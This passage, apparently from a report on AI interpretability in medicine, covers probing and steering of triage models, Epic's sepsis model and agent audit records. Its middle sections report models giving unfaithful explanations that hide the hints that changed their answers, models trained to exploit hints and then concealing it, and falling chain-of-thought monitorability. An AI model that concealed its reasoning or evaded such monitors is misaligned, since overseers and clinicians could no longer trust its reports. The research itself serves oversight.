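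To build such graphs, the researchers first train a replacement for the model's multi-layer perceptrons that approximates their outputs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then run the prompt, copy the attention patterns from the real model, and add "error nodes" wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they indicate how much the features leave unexplained. Finally, the researchers remove everything that contributed little to the answer and group the remaining features by hand.

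Features for pre-eclampsia were active even though the prompt never mentioned the condition. The woman's pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by her blood pressure, while her pain, headache and raised liver enzymes contributed less. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for other signs of the condition, including protein in the urine. Protein in the urine and disturbed vision were the model's two leading answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active.

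The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it on Claude with the suppression experiment mentioned above, which changed the question from one about vision to one about appetite. The suppression also switched off the features for further signs of pre-eclampsia, as the graph predicted.

However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even one of their medical examples was unclear. A man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The features for acute coronary syndrome favoured this question but received only weak input from his symptoms, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed that diagnosis against heart failure.

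The pre-eclampsia case was also an easy one that the model handled well. Suppressing the right features made its answer worse, but a hospital would want to use this kind of intervention to improve bad answers.

### Four hundred triage cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, read a model's internals and tried to correct its errors in triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. They used 400 cases. A physician wrote 200, of which 132 contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction, a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The other 200 were anonymised messages about real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians independently labelled every case.

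Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model from Alibaba, caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. The other model, Steerling-8B, caught 51 hazards (35 per cent) and raised false alarms on 78 benign cases (30 per cent), so it was barely better than flagging cases at random.

Basu and colleagues then trained probes on Qwen's activations, averaged over all the words in each message. The best probe, at a late layer, separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They concluded that Qwen's activations contained near-perfect information about the hazards but that its responses often didn't reflect it, and they tried to correct this without retraining the model.

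### Four ways of changing the answer

Steerling is unusual in that some of its computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts. Each concept has a value between 0 and 1 that users can overwrite, and concept steering relies on this. For each case, the researchers overwrote the values of the 20 concepts that differed most between hazards Steerling had caught and hazards it had missed.

To steer Qwen with a sparse autoencoder, the researchers trained one on a middle layer of the model and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then held the top 20 features at their average level across the hazards that Qwen had caught.

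The researchers began activation patching with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the word predictions the model would make if it stopped there. Using it, they found that caught and missed hazards differed most at layer 22. They steered Qwen at that layer with the average activation for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength α.

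The last method, called the truthfulness separator vector, is nearly the same. It adds the same kind of difference at layer 23, which the researchers chose because the probe worked best there.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Same treatment with random concepts, features or direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
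| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high value seen in caught hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | Not reported |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Qwen: activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported |
| Qwen: activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Qwen: separator vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
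| Qwen: separator vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. Overwriting random concepts corrected at least as many errors as overwriting the selected ones, which suggests that the concepts had no useful control over the answer. Setting hazard concepts to zero also corrected some errors, which is odd because it should have made the model less likely to report a hazard. The concepts probably had little influence to begin with, because nearly all their values were below 0.01 and the selected ones differed by only 0.002 on average between caught and missed hazards.

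The separator vector did best. With it, at α = 10, Qwen detected a net 15 more hazards, which would raise its total from 65 to 80 out of 144, or 56 per cent. The team ran out of computing time before finishing the random control at that strength. At α = 5, the separator vector had a net gain of 10, while a random direction corrected 3 errors but lost 9 correct detections, so the direction probably matters.

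The gain may still be smaller than it looks. The paper describes no separate test cases for the vector, so the researchers seem to have tested it on the same hazards they used to compute it, which usually makes a method look better than it is. The comparison also leaves out the 256 benign cases. Pushing every case towards "caught hazard" could make Qwen raise the alarm more often in all cases, correcting some misses but adding false alarms.

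The autoencoder result is the least informative. The team trained the autoencoder on about 63,000 words and word pieces from only 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features (about 9 per cent) were active at once, which is not very sparse. Many of the "hazard" features may also have responded to who wrote the text, because the physician had written 92 per cent of the hazard cases but only 27 per cent of the benign ones.

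No classification changed, even when Basu and colleagues doubled the intervention's strength or used random features. They think later layers compensated for the change. But replacing activations with an autoencoder's imperfect copy would normally change at least a few answers, so the intervention may not have worked as intended. A control with a feature known to change Qwen's behaviour would have settled this, but the paper reports none.

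### Whether Qwen knew about the hazards it missed

The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in Qwen's internals and its output. This is the probe's AUROC (98 per cent) minus Qwen's sensitivity (45 per cent). The two measures aren't comparable, because only sensitivity depends on a threshold.

A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy of 96.25 per cent, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, the probe would have caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90 per cent, so the gap is still large.

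The probe might, however, have learned to recognise the physician's writing instead of danger. Suppose a probe gave every physician-written case the same high score and every real message the same low score. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign case. The probe would rank the hazard higher in 132 × 188 = 24,816 of them, where the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real. In another 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs, both cases come from the same source and would tie, which counts as half. Therefore

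AUROC = (24,816 + 11,232 / 2) / 36,864 = 0.83

A probe could thus score 0.83 on this dataset without using any medical information. Basu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two sources, which could rule this out directly.

The overall score rules out the simplest version of the problem, because the probe must have distinguished hazards from benign cases within the physician-written set. An AUROC of 0.982 means that it misranked about 1.8 per cent of all pairs of one hazard and one benign case, or roughly 660. Even if all 660 were among the 132 × 68 = 8,976 physician-written pairs, the AUROC on those cases alone would still be about 0.92. For the real messages, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.7, and with 12 hazards even a separate score would be imprecise.

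The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer the researchers examined, which is harder to reconcile with "knowledge". The model has done very little processing by then, so the average of the activations mostly reflects which words are in the message. A simple program that counted words might have done almost as well, but the researchers didn't try one. If word counts alone did almost as well, the probe's score would mainly reflect differences in wording between dangerous and harmless messages.

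The probe also had an advantage over Qwen because it learned from hundreds of labelled cases what these physicians counted as a hazard, including privacy problems and patients not taking their prescriptions. Qwen had only a general instruction to look for clinical hazards requiring action.

Part of the gap came from how the researchers scored Qwen's replies. A computer searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor" or "emergency room" and counted a reply without them as a miss. But the instructions had told Qwen that a care coordinator was sharing the patient's message, so it often recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider instead. With a broader list of phrases, Qwen caught 105 hazards, or 73 per cent, which narrows the gap to the probe to between 17 and 27 points.

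Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring doesn't bias the steering results, because they scored steered and unsteered replies the same way. But the scoring may have affected the steering direction. About 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were no longer misses under the broader list, so the difference between caught and missed hazards may partly reflect whether Qwen wrote "your doctor" or "the patient's provider". Some of the corrections may therefore be changes of wording.

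Qwen probably did retain useful information about some hazards that it failed to flag. The study doesn't show that this amounted to near-perfect knowledge.

### Other attempts to correct medical models in 2026

A better-controlled study of steering, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on medical exam questions and focused on those the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got wrong in the others. A probe could tell errors on these questions from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common kind.

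Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the three versions examined more closely, steering changed between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers, so it clearly had an effect. The same code also steered the model's refusals successfully, a kind of control that Basu's autoencoder test lacked. A stronger probe, which separated these errors from correct answers with 81.5 per cent accuracy, gave a gain of only 1.5 points, which could have been chance, so the failure may not be due to a weak probe providing too little signal to steer with.

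The study also offers a reason for the failure. About 88 per cent of the direction associated with these errors overlapped with a general direction separating right from wrong answers. Pushing along this shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Deleting the direction for these errors lowered it by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. The activations that reveal an error therefore seem to be partly the same ones the model needs to answer the question. A small neural network trained to adjust them did slightly better, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104, a net gain of 2.8 points.

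Two studies of other reasoning and factual errors had similar results. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that steering against a probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 per cent, and stronger steering made a smaller model perform worse. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along the directions that detected false statements corrected none of them.

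Steering has had more success with chest X-rays. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used sparse autoencoders to steer three models that write radiology reports. Steering raised a combined measure of report quality by 5 to 17 per cent from each model's starting score. For one model, RadVLM, the researchers also counted the errors in 3,314 test reports. Steering removed 654 missed findings but added 1,112 false ones, and total errors rose by 635.

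The reports scored better anyway because the main measure, GREEN, divides the number of correct findings by the total number of correct findings and errors. A report with 2 correct findings and 3 missed ones scores 2/5, or 0.40. If steering recovers one missed finding but adds two false ones, the report has 3 correct findings and 4 errors, and its score rises to 3/7, or 0.43. A radiologist might accept this trade in a draft that someone will check, but false findings can lead to unnecessary scans. The trade-off was different on a second collection of X-rays, where the same settings reduced total errors by 713.

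In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) had the narrower goal of getting MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, to give the same answer when someone rephrased a question about an X-ray. Restricting one feature that responded to the phrasing reduced contradictory answers by 31 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

How researchers choose features may explain some of the difference. A feature chosen for its effect on the output is a better candidate for steering than one that merely accompanies a mistake. Basu and colleagues chose features that were statistically associated with hazards. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues started with about 500 candidates per layer, switched each off in turn, and measured how the errors changed in 100 reports. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested their feature by removing it, and Anthropic used its graph to look for features that influenced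 the answer.

Even when steering works, simpler methods can work better. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that interpretability researchers should judge their work by the decisions it makes possible and compare it with prompting and further training, which often change behaviour more effectively. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, retraining a small part of MedGemma reduced contradictory answers on one dataset from 6.7 to 4.2 per cent and slightly raised accuracy. Liu gained 7.4 points by having Llama answer each question ten times and taking the most common answer, although this takes ten times as much computing.

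### Larger models

Basu's and Liu's models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may more reliably use what they detect. There is little evidence about the internals of large clinical models, but in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of six models, including the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The models assigned patients to one of five urgency levels. The researchers measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large mistakes count more than small ones.

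Given a complete patient record, Claude scored 0.70. The researchers then showed the models simulated nurse-patient conversations a bit at a time and let them choose when to decide. On 50 of these conversations, Claude scored 0.22 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.28, while three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The models based their decisions mostly on the patient's opening complaint, and deleting much of the later conversation hardly changed their performance.

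Yet both Claude and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs in the later conversation when the researchers asked them to. This supports Basu's broader point that a model can detect a danger without using that information, and the evidence doesn't depend on a probe. It doesn't show whether steering would help.

### Detection as a flag for a clinician

Basu and colleagues suggest running the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person, so a hospital may not need the model to correct itself. If 60 of every 1,000 messages contained a hazard, as in the study's real messages, a probe that caught 90 per cent of hazards and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the other messages would flag 54 hazards and about 56 harmless messages. A clinician would read about 110 messages instead of 1,000, and the probe would miss 6 hazards. On the study's real messages, Qwen's own replies caught only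 3 of 12 hazards.

Those assumptions come mostly from cases that one physician wrote, so a hospital would first need to test the probe on many more real messages. It should also compare the probe with a simple classifier that reads only the text, because the probe is worth using only if it improves on that classifier. Probes sometimes do, as in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where a probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the model's written reasoning.

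Liu's results for medical questions were more modest. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.61 on the test questions. By declining to answer the 40 per cent of questions with the lowest probe scores, the model could raise its accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3 per cent, but someone would still have to answer the questions it declined. Asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.635, but made its answers less accurate.

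A flag can also trigger an automatic correction. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describes a system that monitors a medical model with 100 billion parameters while it writes. When the probes predict a harmful error, the system compares the model's scores for possible next words with those of a copy trained to make medical mistakes, and makes the words that the copy favours less likely to be chosen.

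The correction fully repaired 12.6 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled 1.8 per cent of the safe ones. At those rates, it repairs more answers than it spoils only if more than about 13 per cent were wrong to begin with. The detector is a limiting factor, with an AUROC of 0.85. When Ant Group set the threshold to allow false alarms on at most 10 per cent of safe answers, the detector caught 52 per cent of the harmful ones. Monitoring adds only an estimated 0.06 seconds to an answer that takes about 37 seconds. A hospital could therefore run the probes on every answer and send the flagged ones to a clinician, who would need to remember that many of the unflagged answers could also be wrong.

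## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Probes are only useful to people who can read a model's activations, and most hospitals and schools can't. They send text to a commercial model over the internet and get text back. The model's chain of thought, if the provider shows it, is therefore usually the first evidence deployers see of how it reached an answer. It is also the obvious thing to give someone who asks for an explanation they have a legal right to.

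Many current language models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before they reply. Users see the reply, which may include a short explanation, but often don't see the working. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that the leading commercial providers withhold the full text of the working. "Written reasoning" can therefore mean either the working or the explanation in the reply, and the two can differ a lot.

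### An explanation that leaves out the reason

Suppose an exam question describes a baby with repeated infections and silver hair, and a model correctly picks a rare immune disorder. Someone then adds a line saying that the answer is B, a different disease. The model switches to B and cites the infections and the hair as evidence for it, without mentioning the added line. Each sentence may be medically plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful because it omits what changed the answer.

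Faithfulness is separate from accuracy. If the added line had pointed to the right answer, the model would have been correct, but its explanation could have been just as unfaithful.

Nobody can tell from a model's explanation alone whether it shows how the model reached its answer, so researchers add a cue to the prompt that could influence the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts how this method developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose answers were positioned in a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a larger version of the test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint.

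In the experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, because the reasoning need not mention a hint that didn't affect the answer. They then count how often the written reasoning discloses the hint in those cases. If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning discloses it in 10, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent.

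According to Young, Anthropic found that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of hints at that rate, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

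### Why disclosure rates vary so much

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and wrong hints. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7 per cent, far higher than Anthropic's figures. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently disclose more. The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

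| Hint | Answers that changed to the hinted option | Share that disclosed the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag marks this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

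The models disclosed hints that suggested cheating more often than hints that appealed to an expert or to their own consistency. This is a problem in hospitals, where a senior colleague's opinion is much more likely to influence a model than leaked answers are.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define disclosure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even within Young's study, the rate for the professor hint was 53.9 per cent when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, and 97.3 per cent under a method that mostly counted any mention of it.

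The lowest rate in the table may be partly due to chance. Young ran each question only once with each hint, and any change to a prompt can sometimes change a model's answer. If the new answer happens to be the hinted one, the test counts an undisclosed hint even though the hint had no effect. A sixth hint, which only moved the hinted option to first place, changed 186 answers. If chance also produced 186 of the 650 changes in the first row, and the reasoning disclosed the hint in none of those cases, the rate for the rest would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5.

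Repeating each question helps to separate answers caused by a hint from those the model would have given anyway. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Suppose the hinted answer appears in 3 runs without the hint and 18 with it. The hint has raised the answer's frequency from 10 to 60 per cent, so it accounts for about five in six of the 18 (0.5 / 0.6), and a fair test would require the model to disclose the hint only in those.

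### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the researchers added a one-line hint naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74 per cent of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 per cent. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 per cent of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

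A model has some reason to follow such a hint, since whoever wrote the question might be expected to know the answer. But a doctor reading the reply from ChatGPT or Gemini would see a medical argument and couldn't tell that the answer had come from one added sentence. Claude was more open, but it was no better at resisting the hint.

The same researchers asked the models to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then hid those quotations one at a time. Hiding a quotation changed the answer only about 10 per cent of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review that calls faithfulness the clearest gap in clinical testing, treats this result as a sign that the explanations were rationalisations. The result is weaker evidence than the review suggests, because an exam question often contains several clues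 to the same disease, and a model could use all of them and still answer correctly when one is missing.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions changed wrong answers to right ones at a higher rate than they changed right answers to wrong ones. But ChatGPT had given only 8 wrong answers. Across all the questions, deletions slightly lowered accuracy for all three models.

Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a larger study that compares a model's written reasoning with its reply. They added a misleading sentence to medical questions, either a made-up clinical fact that supported a wrong option or an assertion that the wrong option was correct. Misleading statements also occur in real medical records, for example when staff copy a wrong diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history.

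On 8,627 questions, the bare assertion misled all three models more often than the made-up fact did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49 per cent of the time after the assertion and 21 per cent after the fact. Its rate of choosing the wrong option rose by 71 percentage points when the assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 when it was unattributed and only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. This suggests that GPT-5.4 is less likely to be misled by a patient's wrong self-diagnosis than by an error in a colleague's notes.

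The researchers then checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models disclosed the misleading sentence. They could read the written reasoning of the two models with public weights, and it left out the sentence in 2 to 19 per cent of cases. Replies left out the bare assertion in 73 to 93 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4's replies left it out in 87 per cent of cases, and 61 per cent of those replies adopted the wrong option. Multiplying the two figures gives 53 per cent, so about half of GPT-5.4's replies repeated the wrong answer without mentioning its source.

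A model's working can carry the influence of a hint it never mentions. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 pieces of working from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each one off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any influence towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the working itself. With the made-up fact, the wrong answer reached a probability of 50 per cent about a third of the way through the working. With the bare assertion, this happened nearly three-quarters of the way through, although models may commit to an answer late even when nobody has misled them.

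A reader who looks for poor arguments as well as open mentions can therefore catch more cases. The researchers had a small language model read either the working or the reply and judge whether something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. They set its threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of unaffected answers. When it read the working of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from OpenAI with public weights, it caught 46 per cent of the affected answers. When also given a description of what to look for, it caught 78 per cent, compared with at most 32 per cent from any model's replies. The 78 per cent figure is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data.

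A school could run a similar check on a model that grades essays. The school could add a note with an earlier teacher's mark to some essays, then see whether the grades move towards that mark and whether the comments mention the note.

### Tasks that are too hard without written working

Hints are an unusually hard test of written reasoning because a model can copy a suggested answer with almost no work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer tasks are different, and distinguishes a model's tendency to write down its reasoning from its need to do so.

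A transformer needs to write out long calculations because of its structure. While it produces a word, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it down and reads it back as text. Suppose a small network had three layers and could do one step of arithmetic per layer. It could do three steps without writing anything down, but for a ten-step calculation it would have to write down its results after the third, sixth and ninth steps. Real models are far larger and don't work this neatly, but they also have a limit, and when a calculation exceeds it, the text is part of the computation.

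Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could leave some of its reasoning out of the text, or use words in ways that people can't interpret. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. They warn that for short tasks, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

OpenAI's researchers measure monitorability, which is how well someone who reads a model's written reasoning can predict a particular fact about its behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. They prefer this to asking whether the reasoning is faithful because it is more practical. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its working is incomplete, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes the reader's need for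 legible text from the need for that text to cover enough of the steps that led to the answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Some resemble the hint experiments. Others check whether a reader can tell which method a model used on a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. In almost every setting, reading the model's reasoning was substantially more effective than reading only its actions and replies. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether models altered their judgements to please the user, which had very low monitorability.

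The study suggests two options for deployers. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but this takes more computing power. Deployers can also ask the model afterwards whether it used a hint, though this helps mainly when the monitor can read the new reasoning the model writes in response. The reply itself is less informative, which is a problem for a clinic that sees only the model's replies.

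### Signs in 2026 that monitorability is falling

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports that models mostly failed when researchers told them to keep certain content out of their written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI was optimistic about this result because written reasoning is more likely to be a useful record if models can't shape it even when told to.

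Newer models have weakened this argument. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) explained why this may continue. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, can give them more control over what they write. The March study had found that reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, so a reassuring result may not hold for the next generation of models.

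The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The most striking result, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), was that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems earlier models could solve this way.

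This undermines the argument from necessity for many everyday uses. A nurse may take a few minutes to judge how urgent a patient's message is, and a teacher may take ten to mark a short essay. Maths problems are an imperfect guide to such tasks, but if a model can do maths that would take a person 40 minutes, and do it without writing anything down, it probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning for these tasks either. Its reasoning text may still be informative, but only because models tend to write their reasoning down.

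The results don't show that current models routinely hide their reasoning. Recent models still have difficulty keeping specified content out of very long working. AISI's tests of this used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI says the same of its own tests, and reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But it concludes that developers need ways to check a model's behaviour that don't depend on its written reasoning.

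Linzmayer and Elhadad argue that a provider who withholds a model's written reasoning takes away a hospital's best chance of noticing a corrupted answer. Korbak and colleagues see a risk in publishing it, because a company might then train its models to write reasoning that looks respectable, which could make it less informative. They do not recommend either publishing or withholding it. A provider could reduce this risk by giving hospitals and auditors confidential access while keeping the reasoning out of training, but the hospitals and auditors would have to trust the provider's account of how it trains its models.

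### Recording what an agent did

Written reasoning becomes harder to check when a model acts as an agent. An agent receives a goal, divides it into steps, uses tools such as databases and email, and adjusts its plan as results come in. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) states in its definition that people check an agent much less often than it acts, so a mistake can affect many later steps before anyone notices.

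An organisation can supplement an agent's own account with a record of its actions. Suppose an agent handles repeat prescriptions for a clinic. It reads a patient's file, checks a database of drug interactions, drafts an order and sends it to the pharmacy once a pharmacist approves it.

| Part of the record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The agent received a file that listed a penicillin allergy | Whether the allergy affected its choice of drug |
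| Tool calls | It checked the interactions database at 10:02 and sent the order at 10:04 | Why it chose that drug and dose |
| Approvals | A pharmacist clicked "approve" at 10:03 | Whether the pharmacist read the order carefully |
| Outcomes | The patient collected the drug and had a reaction | Whether another drug would have been safer |

A record of the agent's actions is better evidence of what happened than its chain of thought. If the agent's reasoning mentions a check of the interactions database but the record contains no such query, the check didn't happen. The record is most reliable when the software that carries out the agent's requests creates it automatically, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the mistakes in its reasoning.

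The approval entry doesn't guarantee that the person read the request. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the problems of systems that keep a person in the loop, since someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. A clinic could test for this by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong order and checking whether the pharmacist rejects it.

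Complete records are also difficult to assemble. A 2026 report by the US standards agency NIST lists fragmented logs as an obstacle to monitoring AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. In the prescription example, the clinic, the AI provider and the pharmacy might each hold part of the record, with different clocks and rules on how long to keep it. Syed and colleagues warn that gaps in the record can prevent investigators from reconstructing an incident and leave nobody clearly accountable. More detailed records also contain more private information, so a clinic has to protect them like any other medical file.

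The record alone can't show why the agent chose a drug. The agent may have opened the allergy list and ignored it, much as the network in the smoking example contained information it didn't use. If the record includes the full inputs and the exact model version, investigators can test this by rerunning the case many times with and without the allergy, using simulated tools so that no orders reach a pharmacy. If the agent orders penicillin equally often either way, the allergy entry probably had no effect on its choice.

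This method applies the hint experiment to a real incident, and it works even if the agent's written reasoning is unfaithful. It can show which inputs mattered, but not how the model combined them. An attribution graph might partly reveal that to someone with white-box access. The method also requires the provider to keep the old model available, so a clinic that wants to investigate incidents this way should make that a condition of the contract.

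## What US health regulators require clinicians to be shown

Doctors see only what their software displays, even if their clinic has negotiated a contract that gives it access to logs and old model versions. Two US federal bodies influence what the software displays. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets standards for the electronic health records in which many hospitals run their prediction tools. Both have relied partly on the idea that clinicians can catch bad recommendations if they know enough about where the recommendations come from.

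### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

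The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7 per cent. Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's own documents and research with other health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

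At the study's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent). It detected the other 843, so only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. An alert less than doubled the probability that a patient had sepsis. Only 183 of the detected cases were in patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert was most likely to help.

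The Epic Sepsis Model was simple enough to understand without interpretability research. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes it as a penalised logistic regression, a version of the method that the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had considered safe because they could read its weights. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters. It was opaque because Epic kept the details private, not because it was complex.

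Part of the performance gap probably came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A hospital could have learned of the problem from one line of documentation, without seeing the model's weights.

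Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a gradient-boosted ensemble, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It learns from each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

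The second version is harder to interpret than the first but seems to rank patients much better. The improvement may have little to do with the type of model, since Epic also changed the definition and the training data. The new version still raised many false alarms, and its performance varied so much between hospitals that the researchers advised each hospital to run its own test.

### When decision-support software escapes device regulation

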